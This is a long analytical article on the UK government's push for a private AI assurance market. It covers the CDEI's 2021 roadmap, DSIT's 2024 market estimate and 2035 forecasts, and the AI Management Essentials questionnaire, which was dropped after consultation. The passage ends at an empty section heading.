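# The UK government's case for a private AI assurance market, from CDEI to DSIT

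## What is AI assurance, and why did the UK want a private market for it?

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation behind it, is trustworthy. An auditor who tests a recruitment tool for bias provides assurance, and so does a certifier who checks how a hospital manages the software that analyses its scans. Since 2021 UK governments have argued that private firms should do much of this work, that their checks will make people more willing to adopt AI, and that selling such checks can become a valuable British industry. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, made the case first, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then took it up. DSIT measured the market in 2024 and drafted a self-assessment questionnaire, AI Management Essentials, which the government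 later decided not to publish in final form. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out its plans for independent auditors.

The case began with the CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, published on 8 December 2021 in a short version for decision makers and a much longer one with the supporting analysis. Much of its argument depends on who does the checking. In first-party assurance, an organisation checks its own system. In second-party assurance, the customer checks the supplier. In third-party assurance, the check is done by a firm independent of the one that builds or uses the system. The CDEI accepted that in-house checking sometimes works well, as in banks, which have long had their own teams to test financial models. But it thought that in many cases neither a developer nor its customer could offer convincing proof, because both have a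 business interest in the result.

### Justified trust

The CDEI distinguished trust, which is whether people rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that reliance. People expose themselves and others to harm when they trust an untrustworthy system, and lose the benefit of good technology when they distrust a trustworthy one. The CDEI called trust in a trustworthy system "justified trust", and the purpose of assurance is to produce it.

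Good assurance must therefore sometimes reduce trust. A firm that passes every system it audits may raise confidence in AI, but its audits don't justify that confidence.

The CDEI identifies two obstacles. The first is an information problem, because somebody has to evaluate the system reliably and consistently enough to produce evidence. The second is a communication problem, because that evidence has to reach people in a form they can use. A shop manager may not understand a hundred pages of test results, even if they solve the information problem. A badge on a website is easy to understand but may have no evidence behind it.

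The evidence that a lack of trust was holding back AI adoption was weaker than the argument for assurance required. The CDEI cited its own business survey, in which over a fifth of organisations planning to introduce AI but not yet using it named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. That is a real obstacle, but clearer law might remove it just as well as an audit would.

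### The five elements of an assurance engagement

The CDEI took the structure of an audit from accountancy, which defines an assurance engagement by five elements. In a hypothetical example of how these fit together, a supermarket chain wants to buy a tool that reads job applications and draws up shortlists, but will sign the contract only after an independent bias audit.

- The engagement joins three parties. The software company that made the tool is the responsible party, the audit firm is the practitioner, and the supermarket, which will rely on the result, is the assurance user.
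- The parties agree on a subject matter that someone can identify and measure consistently. "The fairness of the tool" is too vague. They settle on the tool's shortlisting decisions for 10,000 past applications, half from men and half from women.
- They choose criteria, meaning the benchmarks for judging the subject matter. Here the tool passes if it shortlists women at no less than 90% of the rate for men.
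- The auditor gathers evidence that is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). Fifty applications would be too few, and 10,000 applications to a law firm would be the wrong ones.
- The auditor gives a conclusion. The tool shortlisted 1,500 men, or 30%, and 1,200 women, or 24%. The women's rate is 80% of the men's, so the tool fails.

The same tool with the same data would have passed if the parties had agreed on 75% instead of 90%. A buyer therefore learns little from a certificate that reads "audited for bias" without knowing the criterion used. The CDEI thought that agreement on how to measure bias was a more realistic aim than a universal threshold for fairness, which it did not expect. The acceptable level would be left to each setting. It also held that the criteria that ultimately matter are those of the assurance user, in this example the supermarket,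 or at least ones the user has agreed to. The job applicants have the most to lose but are not among the three parties. The CDEI listed "affected individuals" among those who need to understand enough about an AI system to exercise their rights, but under the accounting model they have no say over the criteria.

### Choosing a technique

A bias audit is one of nine techniques that the CDEI arranged along a spectrum from impact assessment to formal verification.

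| Technique | What the assessor does | The CDEI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment | The Canadian government's mandatory questionnaire for its own departments, with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation |
| Impact evaluation | Looks at the same kinds of effect after the system is in use | A human rights assessment that a Council of Europe committee was preparing |
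| Risk assessment | Looks for threats to the business itself, such as a damaged reputation | Holistic AI's automated platform |
| Bias audit | Examines inputs and outputs for unfair bias | Etiq AI's software for insurers, lenders and technology firms |
| Compliance audit | Compares an organisation's conduct with its own policies or with the law | ForHumanity's audit rules, each with a yes-or-no answer |
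| Certification | Attests, as an independent body, that a product, organisation or person meets a standard | The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute's certificate |
| Conformity assessment | Tests, inspects or certifies a product before it goes on sale | The medicines regulator's work on AI in medical devices |
| Performance testing | Measures a system against set benchmarks | Fiddler's monitoring tools |
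| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that a system satisfies a requirement | Imandra's reasoning engine |

The right technique depends on the kind of risk. Formal verification suits properties that an assessor can state exactly and measure with near certainty. It does not work for ambiguous questions, and the CDEI noted that nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Impact assessment can handle uncertainty and harms that nobody can yet observe, but it relies on expert judgement, which is slow and hard to scale up.

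Choosing the wrong assurance method can do damage. An assessor who promises that a system will cause no social harm gives the client false certainty, and the client may then stop looking for problems. Deliberating at length over a question that an agreed test could settle wastes money. Even where performance testing is the right method, it shows only whether a system meets its specification. According to the CDEI, most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing. It therefore wanted assessors to combine techniques, and to examine how an organisation runs a system as well as the system's outputs.

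### Why a market, and what the CDEI asked for

The CDEI gave practical reasons for wanting private firms to provide AI assurance. Central regulators could not keep up with demand if they did all the checking, and nobody outside would set or enforce good practice if developers checked their own systems. Assurance also requires data scientists for testing, auditors for compliance and risk specialists for the more open questions, and few companies could employ all of these people themselves.

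The government also gave an economic reason. In a foreword to the CDEI's short version, Chris Philp, then technology minister, predicted that the UK could lead "a new multi-billion pound industry". British standards had already become the international standards for quality management and information security, and the CDEI hoped AI assurance would be a similar export.

What existed in 2021 fell well short of that. Companies bought assurance mainly to protect their reputations, and the CDEI warned that this invited "ethics washing", in which a firm commissions only the checks that will flatter it. It named six areas for work, and gave different people a job in each:

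- On demand, it asked companies that build, buy or use AI to establish which risks they answer for, and then to ask their suppliers and their own teams for evidence.
- On the market itself, it asked government, regulators and business to encourage a range of services that would fill gaps in skills and serve more than the needs of developers.
- On standards, it asked standards bodies to begin with a standard for how organisations manage AI, which became ISO/IEC 42001, and with common ways to measure risks such as bias. It gave lower priority to pass marks for performance, on which it expected little agreement.
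- On professionalisation, it asked bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and BCS, the professional body for computing, to try out their existing ways of vouching for firms and practitioners. It thought it too early to pick one.
- On regulation, it asked regulators to translate their concerns about AI into guidelines specific enough for an assessor to check.
- On independent research, it asked companies to open their systems to outside researchers, as many do in cyber security, where some pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws. It asked researchers in turn to work on problems that industry has.

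The CDEI itself promised to produce a guide to assurance techniques, run projects with police forces, local councils and defence organisations, and provide a forum where the accreditation and professional bodies could work out their options. Across the six areas, it never asked Parliament for a general duty to buy assurance.

The CDEI intended the market to complement law, not replace it. Regulation and standards would set out what an AI system should do, and assurance would supply reliable information about whether it does. Regulators could then spend their limited time on high-risk, contentious or novel cases and leave broader good practice to the market. On this view, clear requirements from regulators create work for auditors by giving them something to audit against. The CDEI considered the AI "audits" of the day closer to advice because they lacked common standards.

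The CDEI also wrote that assurance could serve "as an alternative to more formal regulatory compliance", with industry codes, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values as the criteria. It thought this especially useful because AI is so hard to regulate well. Here assurance starts to look like a substitute for regulation rather than a complement to it. The CDEI recognised that government and regulators could disagree about this, since regulators may want specific rules to enforce while ministers prefer to hold back from making them.

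### The precedents

Cyber security was the CDEI's main evidence that such an industry could grow. In 2019 the sector had 43,000 full-time staff and added almost £4 billion to the UK economy, and the CDEI suggested that AI assurance could be worth "multiple billions" if it grew in the same way. The extended version also cited data assurance, a younger market in which firms check the quality and handling of data. Research for the non-profit Open Data Institute had found 890 such firms in the UK, with 30,000 staff, and 58% of them had incorporated within the previous ten years.

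These figures show that British firms can make money by helping others to manage digital risk, but they are weaker evidence of how much the AI assurance market will grow. Much of what the cyber security industry sells is protection, such as monitoring and defence against attacks. Only part of it is assurance in the CDEI's sense, so £4 billion overstates the size of the comparable market. Buyers also have different motives. A company with poor cyber security stands to lose its own data and money, whereas a company with a biased hiring tool may lose nothing that it notices, because the harm falls on the applicants it turned away. The CDEI recognised this incentive problem in its discussion of demand but did not account for it in its growth forecast. The data assurance figures give the number and age of the firms, which is little evidence of why their customers buy.

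The CDEI drew its other comparisons from financial reporting, food safety, medical technology and aviation, where legislation compels at least some companies to submit to checks or meet enforceable safety rules. The CDEI took the five elements of an engagement from accountancy, but larger British companies have their accounts audited because company law requires it. The largest question the precedents left open was whether a market could grow to a comparable size without such legal requirements.

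### The limits that the CDEI acknowledged

The CDEI listed several tensions that even a mature assurance system can only manage. Developers and the executives who buy from them may both want a fair AI system, but each would prefer the other to be accountable for it. Regulators and companies strike different balances between reducing risk and encouraging new products. Disclosing too much about how a system works lets people adjust their answers to get the result they want, while disclosing too little leaves them with reassuring but meaningless explanations.

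The CDEI's two cautionary examples came from long-established systems of checking. Volkswagen programmed its cars to give false emissions figures in tests, and before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest grade to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless. The CDEI called such failures exceptions in a well-functioning system. But the rating agencies are an awkward exception for its argument, because they were private third parties that sold judgements about trustworthiness, the same role the CDEI had in mind for AI auditors.

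Access was a more immediate difficulty. An outside auditor needs to see the model and often the data behind it, but a company may refuse for fear of losing trade secrets. Privacy can also get in the way, because good practice is to collect little personal data, while a test for bias may need records of applicants' sex or ethnicity. The CDEI left both problems for the parties to settle case by case.

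### The five-year forecast and the policy's changing owners

In December 2021 the CDEI set out a vision of "a thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years", which gives a deadline of 8 December 2026. It gave no measure for either "thriving" or "effective". A count of firms and revenue can test whether the ecosystem is thriving, but whether it is effective depends on the quality of the audits.

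The government has since renamed the CDEI, which made the forecast, and the department that inherited it no longer exists. In 2021 the CDEI worked closely with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. On 7 February 2023 the government created DSIT from parts of that department and the business department, according to a statement on DSIT's accounts (DSIT, 2026). The CDEI became part of DSIT, and the government later renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA). The government was still launching initiatives under the policy in June 2026, when it set up a consortium on assurance with BCS, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

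Six weeks later Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced AI models. The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance. In September three ministers gave more detail in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The expanded business department would take AI growth, investment and infrastructure, but a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that the government expected to settle the rest by the end of that month.

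Assurance could belong on either side of this division, with the business department as an industry to promote or with the Cabinet Office as a way to govern AI. As of early December 2026, it is unclear which of them is responsible for it. The closest to a responsible minister is Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who serves in both. In September he wrote from the Cabinet Office to the chair of a committee, answering the committee's questions about AI regulation (Narayan, 2026). In November the government's website still listed the 2025 roadmap under DSIT's name, with a note that it dates from the previous government.

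Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argued that no public body is better placed than AISI to anchor the market. They wanted it to supply common testing tools and help define what government buyers should require of an assurance firm. They conceded that this lies outside the institute's current remit, which is security research, and that ministers would have to decide to widen it.

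## How large is the UK's AI assurance market, and how sound are the growth forecasts?

The government first estimated the market's size in November 2024, three years after the CDEI predicted that it could be worth billions. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA).

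GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up to produce it. An audit firm that bills its clients £1 million and spends £300,000 on software, cloud computing and outside advice has a GVA of £700,000, which covers its staff's pay and its profit. GVA is normally lower than revenue, and people often confuse the two. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes the £1.01 billion as revenues.

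### Who the 524 firms are

DSIT divided the suppliers into four types.

| Type of firm | Number | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The 84 specialised companies, most of them small, account for £0.36 billion of the GVA, and the other 440 firms account for the remaining £0.65 billion. DSIT left out universities and non-profits because they do not sell their services. It counted advice and training as assurance, along with technical tools for assessing AI systems, so a firm can be among the 524 without having done any audits.

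The government's case depends on independent checks, but the largest group of suppliers is AI developers. DSIT suggested that developers lead the market because they can inspect the inner workings of their own models. It also reported that members of the public in its focus groups would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT acknowledged that third-party firms make up a "relatively small portion" of the market.

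DSIT did not say how much of the market is third-party assurance, but its staffing figures allow a rough estimate. Specialised firms and developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for diversified firms and in-house adopters. If those 500 people are as productive as the average, they add about £40 million. Including the specialised firms brings the total to about £0.4 billion, or two-fifths of the headline figure. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate excludes developers, and a developer that sells a testing tool to a bank is independent of the bank's own chatbot. DSIT did not separate the work developers do for customers from the checks they run on their own products. The true figure could also be lower, since much of what specialised firms sell may be advice.

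The estimate of 12,572 assurance workers also looks large compared with the AI industry as a whole. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts AI-related employment across the UK at about 64,500 in 2023, which would mean about one assurance worker for every five people in AI jobs. That is easier to believe if many of the assurance workers are developers' staff who test their own company's products.

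### How the estimate was made

A consultancy produced the numbers for DSIT, and Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* is its short summary of the work. The contract was worth £159,725 and ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024, according to the award notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website. DSIT published the full economic assessment as Annex 1 to its report. Neither the main report nor the summary explains the method, and together they leave these questions unanswered:

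- How did Frontier find the firms, and what did a firm have to sell to be counted?
- How much of a mixed company's turnover did Frontier attribute to assurance?
- How uncertain are the totals?
- How did Frontier measure the American, German and French markets?
- How did it estimate what buyers might be willing to spend?

Frontier may have found the AI assurance firms in the same way that an earlier project counted data assurance companies, though this is unclear. The Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market* describes how that project's researchers used software that reads the websites of more than two million UK businesses to search for set keywords. This method is good at finding young firms that official industry codes miss, but it selects companies by the words they use, and some of them may earn little from the service.

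The way it attributed turnover to assurance could change the total a great deal. Suppose a developer has a turnover of £50 million and a small team that tests models for clients. Attributing 10% of that turnover to assurance gives £5 million, while attributing 5% gives £2.5 million. Developers and diversified firms make up 407 of the 524 suppliers, so much of the £0.65 billion outside the specialised companies depends on such judgements.

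DSIT gave no range for the number of firms, their staff or their GVA, but its ranges for where suppliers are located are wide, with between 47% and 69% in London. If there were more than a fifth of firms that Frontier could not place inside or outside the capital, an exact count of 524 is more precise than the data can support.

DSIT also claimed that the UK market is larger relative to its economy than the markets of the United States, Germany and France. DSIT explained in a footnote that it compared each market with its country's 2023 GDP, but the main report has no figures for the other three countries. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so the American market could be seven times as large as the UK's and still rank lower on this measure. A search that found a larger share of British companies than of German or French ones would also have favoured the UK.

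### From 17 specialised firms to 84

DSIT counted 84 specialised companies, a figure that is not directly comparable with the 17 in an earlier government study. DSIT compared the two and concluded that this part of the market had "grown significantly in the space of 2 years".

The 17 "dedicated" AI assurance companies come from a list of 3,170 AI companies that a different team, led by Perspective Economics, compiled for DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023). The study defined a dedicated AI company as one whose main source of revenue is its own AI technology, so a consultancy that audits other people's models might not qualify. Frontier's specialised companies only had to offer assurance as part of their core business. The 2023 study also covered the whole AI industry and mentioned assurance in a single text box, whereas Frontier was looking specifically for assurance firms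 and was likely to find more.

The 2023 study put the 17 companies' revenues at just over £34 million. A GVA of £0.36 billion implies that the 84 had revenues of at least £360 million, more than ten times as much. DSIT published the first study in March 2023 and Frontier's contract ended in March 2024, so the interval was closer to one year than two. It is hard to believe that revenues really grew that much in about a year. The number of specialised firms probably rose, but the two studies cannot show by how much.

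The 2025 roadmap's ministerial foreword refers to "over 524 companies", but its introduction says DSIT's 2024 analysis identified "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The number 161 does not appear in the main 2024 report, and no combination of the four types of firm adds up to it. Perhaps 161 of the suppliers have their headquarters in Britain and the rest are foreign companies with British offices, but DSIT did not explain the difference, so the two numbers cannot yet be reconciled.

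### Why the market is smaller than it might be

Frontier concluded that supply and demand are both below their potential. DSIT estimated that buyers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the market's current turnover. This range measures turnover, so adding it to the £1.01 billion of GVA would not give the size of a fully grown market. It also describes possible spending rather than unmet demand from customers who are ready to buy.

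Frontier Economics attributed the shortfall to four barriers, all standard economic explanations for why a market may produce too little of something useful.

- **Information asymmetries** arise when one side of a deal knows more than the other. A council that wants to audit its benefits software cannot tell a careful auditor from a careless one, so it chooses the cheaper. Careful auditors then struggle to charge for their extra work.
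- **Positive externalities** are benefits that go to people who do not pay. When a bank pays for a bias audit of its lending model, some of the gain goes to borrowers, and some to rival banks if the public comes to trust automated lending. The bank counts only its own gain, and may decide that the audit is not worth the price.
- **AI market uncertainty** makes people put off spending. A start-up could build a tool to check AI systems against the rules of one country, but the rules or the technology may have changed before it has made its money back.
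- **Coordination failure** occurs when everyone would gain from acting together but nobody gains from going first. If ten auditors measure fairness in ten ways, customers cannot compare their reports. An auditor that gives up its own method gains nothing unless the others adopt the same one.

Frontier identified five areas of policy that could help with some of these barriers: raising awareness of AI risks and of what assurance can do, creating incentives to use it, accrediting products and professionals, supporting research and development, and forming consortiums of the organisations involved. Accreditation would help the council to choose an auditor, and a consortium could help the ten auditors to agree on a method. Raising awareness would do little about externalities, because the bank may already understand the benefits to borrowers and still have no reason to pay for them unless it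 is given an incentive.

None of the five policies involves clarifying regulation, although much of the uncertainty that DSIT reported from Frontier's analysis was about how UK rules would apply to AI in future and how they would fit with foreign regimes such as the European Union's AI Act. Frontier's summary also does not estimate how much growth each policy would add.

### The forecasts for 2035

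The government has published two forecasts for 2035, and the second is almost three times the first.

| | 2024 forecast | 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GVA in 2035 | £6.53 billion | £18.8 billion |
| Multiple of £1.01 billion | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Annual growth needed from 2024 | 18.5% | 30.4% |
| Annual growth needed from 2023 | 16.8% | 27.6% |
| Value in 2026 if growth is steady from 2024 | £1.42 billion | £1.72 billion |

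DSIT's 2025 roadmap dates the £1.01 billion figure to 2024, but the underlying data are probably from 2023 or earlier, because Frontier's contract ended in March 2024, before companies could have filed accounts for that year. If growth is measured from the earlier date, the rate needed to meet the forecast is slightly lower.

Frontier reached £6.53 billion by assuming that the market would keep growing as it had over the previous five years. The main report does not give that growth rate, but the forecast implies about 18.5% a year. At that rate, the market would have been worth around £430 million in 2019, two years before the CDEI described an industry that was only beginning to form. Small markets can grow quickly for five years because a few new firms make a large difference, but keeping up the same rate for another eleven years is much harder. In 2035 alone, the market would have to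 add about £1 billion, as much as its total value in 2024.

DSIT was inconsistent about what the £6.53 billion depends on. In the body of the 2024 report, as in Frontier's summary, the market reaches that figure if past growth continues, "even if many current market barriers continue to exist". In the foreword, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken". The two statements are compatible if the market would reach £6.53 billion without government action, and action accounts for anything above it. But then the forecast is no evidence that the government's programme would achieve anything, although someone who read only the foreword could easily think it was.

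DSIT argued, reasonably, that demand for assurance would rise with the use of AI. It supported the point with an American prediction that the UK's AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035, which is over five times the $184 billion that the same passage cites as an estimate for the whole world's AI industry in 2024. DSIT's 2024 sector study has since provided better evidence. It reported that the AI revenue of companies in the UK rose by about 68% in 2024, to £23.9 billion. But 96% of the increase came from diversified companies, and the largest contributors included Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta. Companies this large can employ their own testers, so their growth may bring independent auditors less work than the total suggests.

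The £18.8 billion figure has weaker support. DSIT's 2025 roadmap said the market could reach "over £18.8 billion" if barriers to widespread AI adoption were addressed, but gave no source, method or assumptions. A written statement to Parliament on the same day, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), instead said "as much as £18.8 billion", making the figure a maximum rather than a minimum. It may come from a high-growth scenario in Frontier's work, although Frontier's summary mentions only £6.53 billion. According to the 2023 sector study, £18.8 billion is also the amount of private investment that UK AI companies had raised since 2016. This is probably a coincidence, but it can't be confirmed without a stated source.

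The market could grow rapidly, because AI has spread quickly since 2024 and a serious accident or a new legal duty could lead many companies to seek an auditor. But a minister deciding how much to spend on the industry should not rely on the £18.8 billion forecast, which, unlike the £6.53 billion projection, has no stated assumption that readers can judge.

### The same figures in 2026

There appears to be no newer measurement of the UK's AI assurance market. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, January 2026) repeats both the £1.01 billion and the £18.8 billion, and cites only the roadmap for the second. It also quotes a forecast of $276 billion for the global market in 2030, which is one and a half times DSIT's figure for the whole AI industry in 2024. In June the trade association techUK wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes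 its Next Step* that Britain's market "already outpaces" the American and German ones relative to the size of its economy. The closest thing to a new study is Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, which DSIT commissioned in November 2024, but it covers a related market.

The government has commissioned an analysis of the cyber security sector every year since 2018, as the 2023 sector study notes, so anyone can see how fast that sector is growing. For AI assurance there is only one estimate, based on research that ended in March 2024. A second count using the same method would show whether the market is near the £1.42 billion that the lower forecast implies for 2026.

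## Can government create demand for assurance without requiring it?

No general law in the UK requires a company to have its AI systems checked, so the size of the market depends largely on how many companies choose to pay for checks. The CDEI thought clear guidelines from regulators would help by giving auditors something to check against. Since then the government has relied mostly on explaining assurance to businesses, and for fifteen months it also considered using its own purchasing power.

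### Why companies pay for assurance voluntarily

Most companies that buy AI assurance do so to protect their reputations, according to the economic analysis in DSIT's 2024 report. This motive is strongest where the public would notice a failure. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian will be in the news, but a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women may not be, because each applicant sees only her own rejection.

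Customers can also make assurance a condition of their contracts, and the government is a large enough customer that doing so could change a whole industry's practices. Investors could ask for an audit before buying a stake in an AI company, and insurers could charge less to companies that have passed one. DSIT's report has no figures on how often either happens.

Foreign law is another motive for buying assurance. DSIT cited a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, that suggested more British buyers now have foreign legislation in mind when they look for assurance. The examples were the European Union's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits of hiring tools. Other governments created this demand, and it is limited to British companies that do business in those places.

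### What businesses know about assurance

DSIT blamed weak demand mainly on a lack of understanding. DG Cities, a consultancy, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries for the department and interviewed 30 senior leaders in self-driving vehicles, financial services and recruitment. Only 44% of those surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complies with existing UK regulation, and 43% of firms felt they had a limited understanding of both the UK's approach to regulation and other countries' approaches. Familiarity with assurance techniques varied widely.

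| Technique | Share of respondents familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards (short documents on a model's purpose and limits) | 37% |
| Red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) | 35% |

Businesses already use the techniques at the top for other purposes. Almost every company has done a risk assessment for fire or workplace safety, so the 98% is weak evidence of knowledge about AI. The survey is also better evidence of what managers know than of what they would buy, because a manager can understand what a bias audit is and still decide that it is not worth the money. DSIT did not report how many respondents had ever paid an outside assessor, or what would persuade them to.

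The CDEI had studied the same three sectors two years earlier, through ministerial roundtables, interviews and an online survey. It chose them because their risks differ: discrimination in recruitment, fraud and cyberattack in finance, and danger to life on the roads. *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) reported a "notable desire for signposted guidance", and in response the CDEI worked with techUK to collect case studies of good practice. DSIT still found limited understanding in 2024. The two studies are too different to show whether the guidance helped, but DSIT's finding is not encouraging for a policy that consists largely of more guidance.

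Newer evidence on what companies do comes from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers the fourth survey of the industry's use of AI by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety.

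About 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire, so the percentages are approximate. Some suppliers may also have based their assurances on independent audits. But finance is one of the sectors where specialised assurance companies find most of their customers. If most firms there rely on suppliers' assurances, voluntary demand for third-party checks is probably weaker in industries with less experience of managing risk.

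### AI Management Essentials

DSIT's most developed attempt to raise demand was AI Management Essentials (AIME), a free questionnaire that organisations would use to assess how they manage AI. The consultation draft, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), drew on the EU's AI Act, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, and the risk management framework of the American standards institute NIST. DSIT looked for principles common to all three, turned them into questions, and tested a prototype in three pilots with companies and three workshops. Completing the questionnaire would not show that a company complied with the Act, the standard or the framework.

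The draft had ten sections under three themes.

| Theme | Sections | Examples of what the questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record, AI policy, fairness | Whether staff can read the organisation's AI policy and know who is responsible for what |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation, data protection | Whether the organisation has decided when a fault would be serious enough to stop using a system |
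| Communication | Issue reporting, third-party communication | Whether employees and outsiders can report a problem, anonymously or in confidence |

The first question was whether the organisation kept a record of its AI systems. Companies that answered yes then gave the proportion of their systems the record covered and how often they reviewed them, while those that answered no skipped to the next section. The fairness section included the question "Do you have clear definitions of fairness with respect to these AI systems?", with the options "yes, for all", "yes, for some" and "not for any". Another question, harder for companies that buy ready-made AI, was whether they had records of all the data used to train it.

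AIME assessed an organisation's management processes, not its AI products, and none of its questions called for test results. The supermarket in the earlier example could have given the best answer to every fairness question by defining fairness, monitoring it and reviewing its monitoring twice a year, while still using a hiring tool that shortlists women at 80% of the rate for men.

DSIT modelled AIME on Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protection against cyberattacks that covers five areas, including firewalls and software updates. To get the basic certificate, companies answer a questionnaire and an outside body checks their answers. The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts. AIME also used a questionnaire, but no outside body checked the answers, and DSIT did not plan to issue a certificate.

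DSIT hoped to copy the link to government contracts. In its 2024 report, it said it was looking to build AIME into procurement "in the medium term", so that companies selling AI to the government would have to complete it. This would have been the strongest measure in the programme, since a supplier that ignored it could lose business. But AIME is a self-assessment, so independent auditors would have gained little unless the government also required someone to check the answers.

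### The consultation

The consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and drew 65 responses from businesses, trade associations, professional bodies, researchers and legal services. The government's response, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), reported that the "vast majority" considered AIME valuable, but gave no counts for any question. DSIT had not yet written the scoring system or the recommendations planned for the final version, so respondents could judge only the questions.

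They disagreed about whether small firms, the main intended users, could cope with the tool. Responsible AI UK (2025), a network of researchers, did not find it overly burdensome, because many questions resembled those in existing data protection risk assessments. It expected that requiring government suppliers to use the tool would not harm competition. CIPL (2025), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, also thought most of the questionnaire was manageable.

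Small firms that tried it were less positive. According to ICAEW's *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), they thought completing it properly would be unrealistic and doubted the benefits would justify the effort. ICAEW added that many small firms cannot tell whether the software they buy contains AI. DSIT had suggested that a chief technology officer or an AI ethics officer might fill in the form, but a small business is unlikely to have either and might need to hire a consultant. ICAEW did not say how many firms took part, but their responses are the most direct evidence on the question.

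Even within BCS, the computing body, experts disagreed about whether using AIME in procurement would harm competition. *BCS' Response* (Penketh, 2025) collected the views of six experts. Two expected no harm, while a third thought it would add to small firms' work when larger rivals could simply point to international standards. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, called the tool clear in *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, but wanted more support for small firms if procurement rules included it. CGI, a governance institute, had the same concern.

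Part of the difficulty was that one questionnaire had to serve everyone from a company training its own models to a shop using a chatbot. The shop cannot know what data went into the chatbot, and CIPL expected that few buyers could answer yes to the question about training data because many suppliers do not publish the information. ICAEW wanted separate versions for developers and users. Responsible AI UK wanted an added section on who is accountable when something goes wrong, and some of the BCS experts wanted one on the benefits of AI. Adding these sections to a single form would have made it even harder for small firms.

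The other weakness was that nobody would check the answers. ICAEW pointed out that the questionnaire required no evidence, so a business could answer "yes" throughout even if it lacked the processes. Alan Brown, one of the BCS experts, warned that suppliers would give superficial answers unless government buyers had the expertise to question them. DSIT also reported calls for some kind of audit in its response. ICAEW suggested certification, and proposed that the government talk to insurers, since a Cyber Essentials certificate can give a company some insurance cover. CIPL wanted the government to accept certificates under existing international standards instead of a completed questionnaire. This would make accreditation against ISO/IEC 42001 more important.

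These two criticisms conflict. An outside check would make the answers more useful to a government buyer, but it would also cost more, and small firms were already struggling with the free version. Respondents suggested a compromise that would base the requirements on company size or contract value. CIPL proposed varying them by risk, with AIME voluntary for the safest systems.

### The decision not to publish

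DSIT adopted none of these compromises. On 6 February 2026, a year after the consultation closed, it announced that it would not publish AIME and therefore would not require it in procurement. It acknowledged the tool's scope had been too broad. It did not explain why a version only for large contracts would have failed, although it reported that the "overwhelming majority" of respondents thought a procurement requirement would be a strong incentive for good practice.

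In place of AIME, DSIT planned simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. Such guidance may help a shop owner choose a chatbot, but it gives nobody a new reason to pay for an audit. The commitment was also loose, since the response begins with a plan to develop the guidance but ends by referring to "any work we undertake" on it, and gives no date. DSIT's web page for the consultation, *AI Management Essentials tool*, lists no update after 6 February, and it is unclear whether any guidance has appeared elsewhere.

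ICAEW's response had already given a reason to doubt that a voluntary tool would spread. It cited a government survey that found only a tenth of organisations had heard of Cyber Essentials ten years after its launch. About a fifth had controls in all five areas the scheme covers, so some were protecting themselves without knowing about it. AIME would have started without the certificate and the link to government contracts that Cyber Essentials had.

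### The AI Assurance Platform and the Terminology Tool

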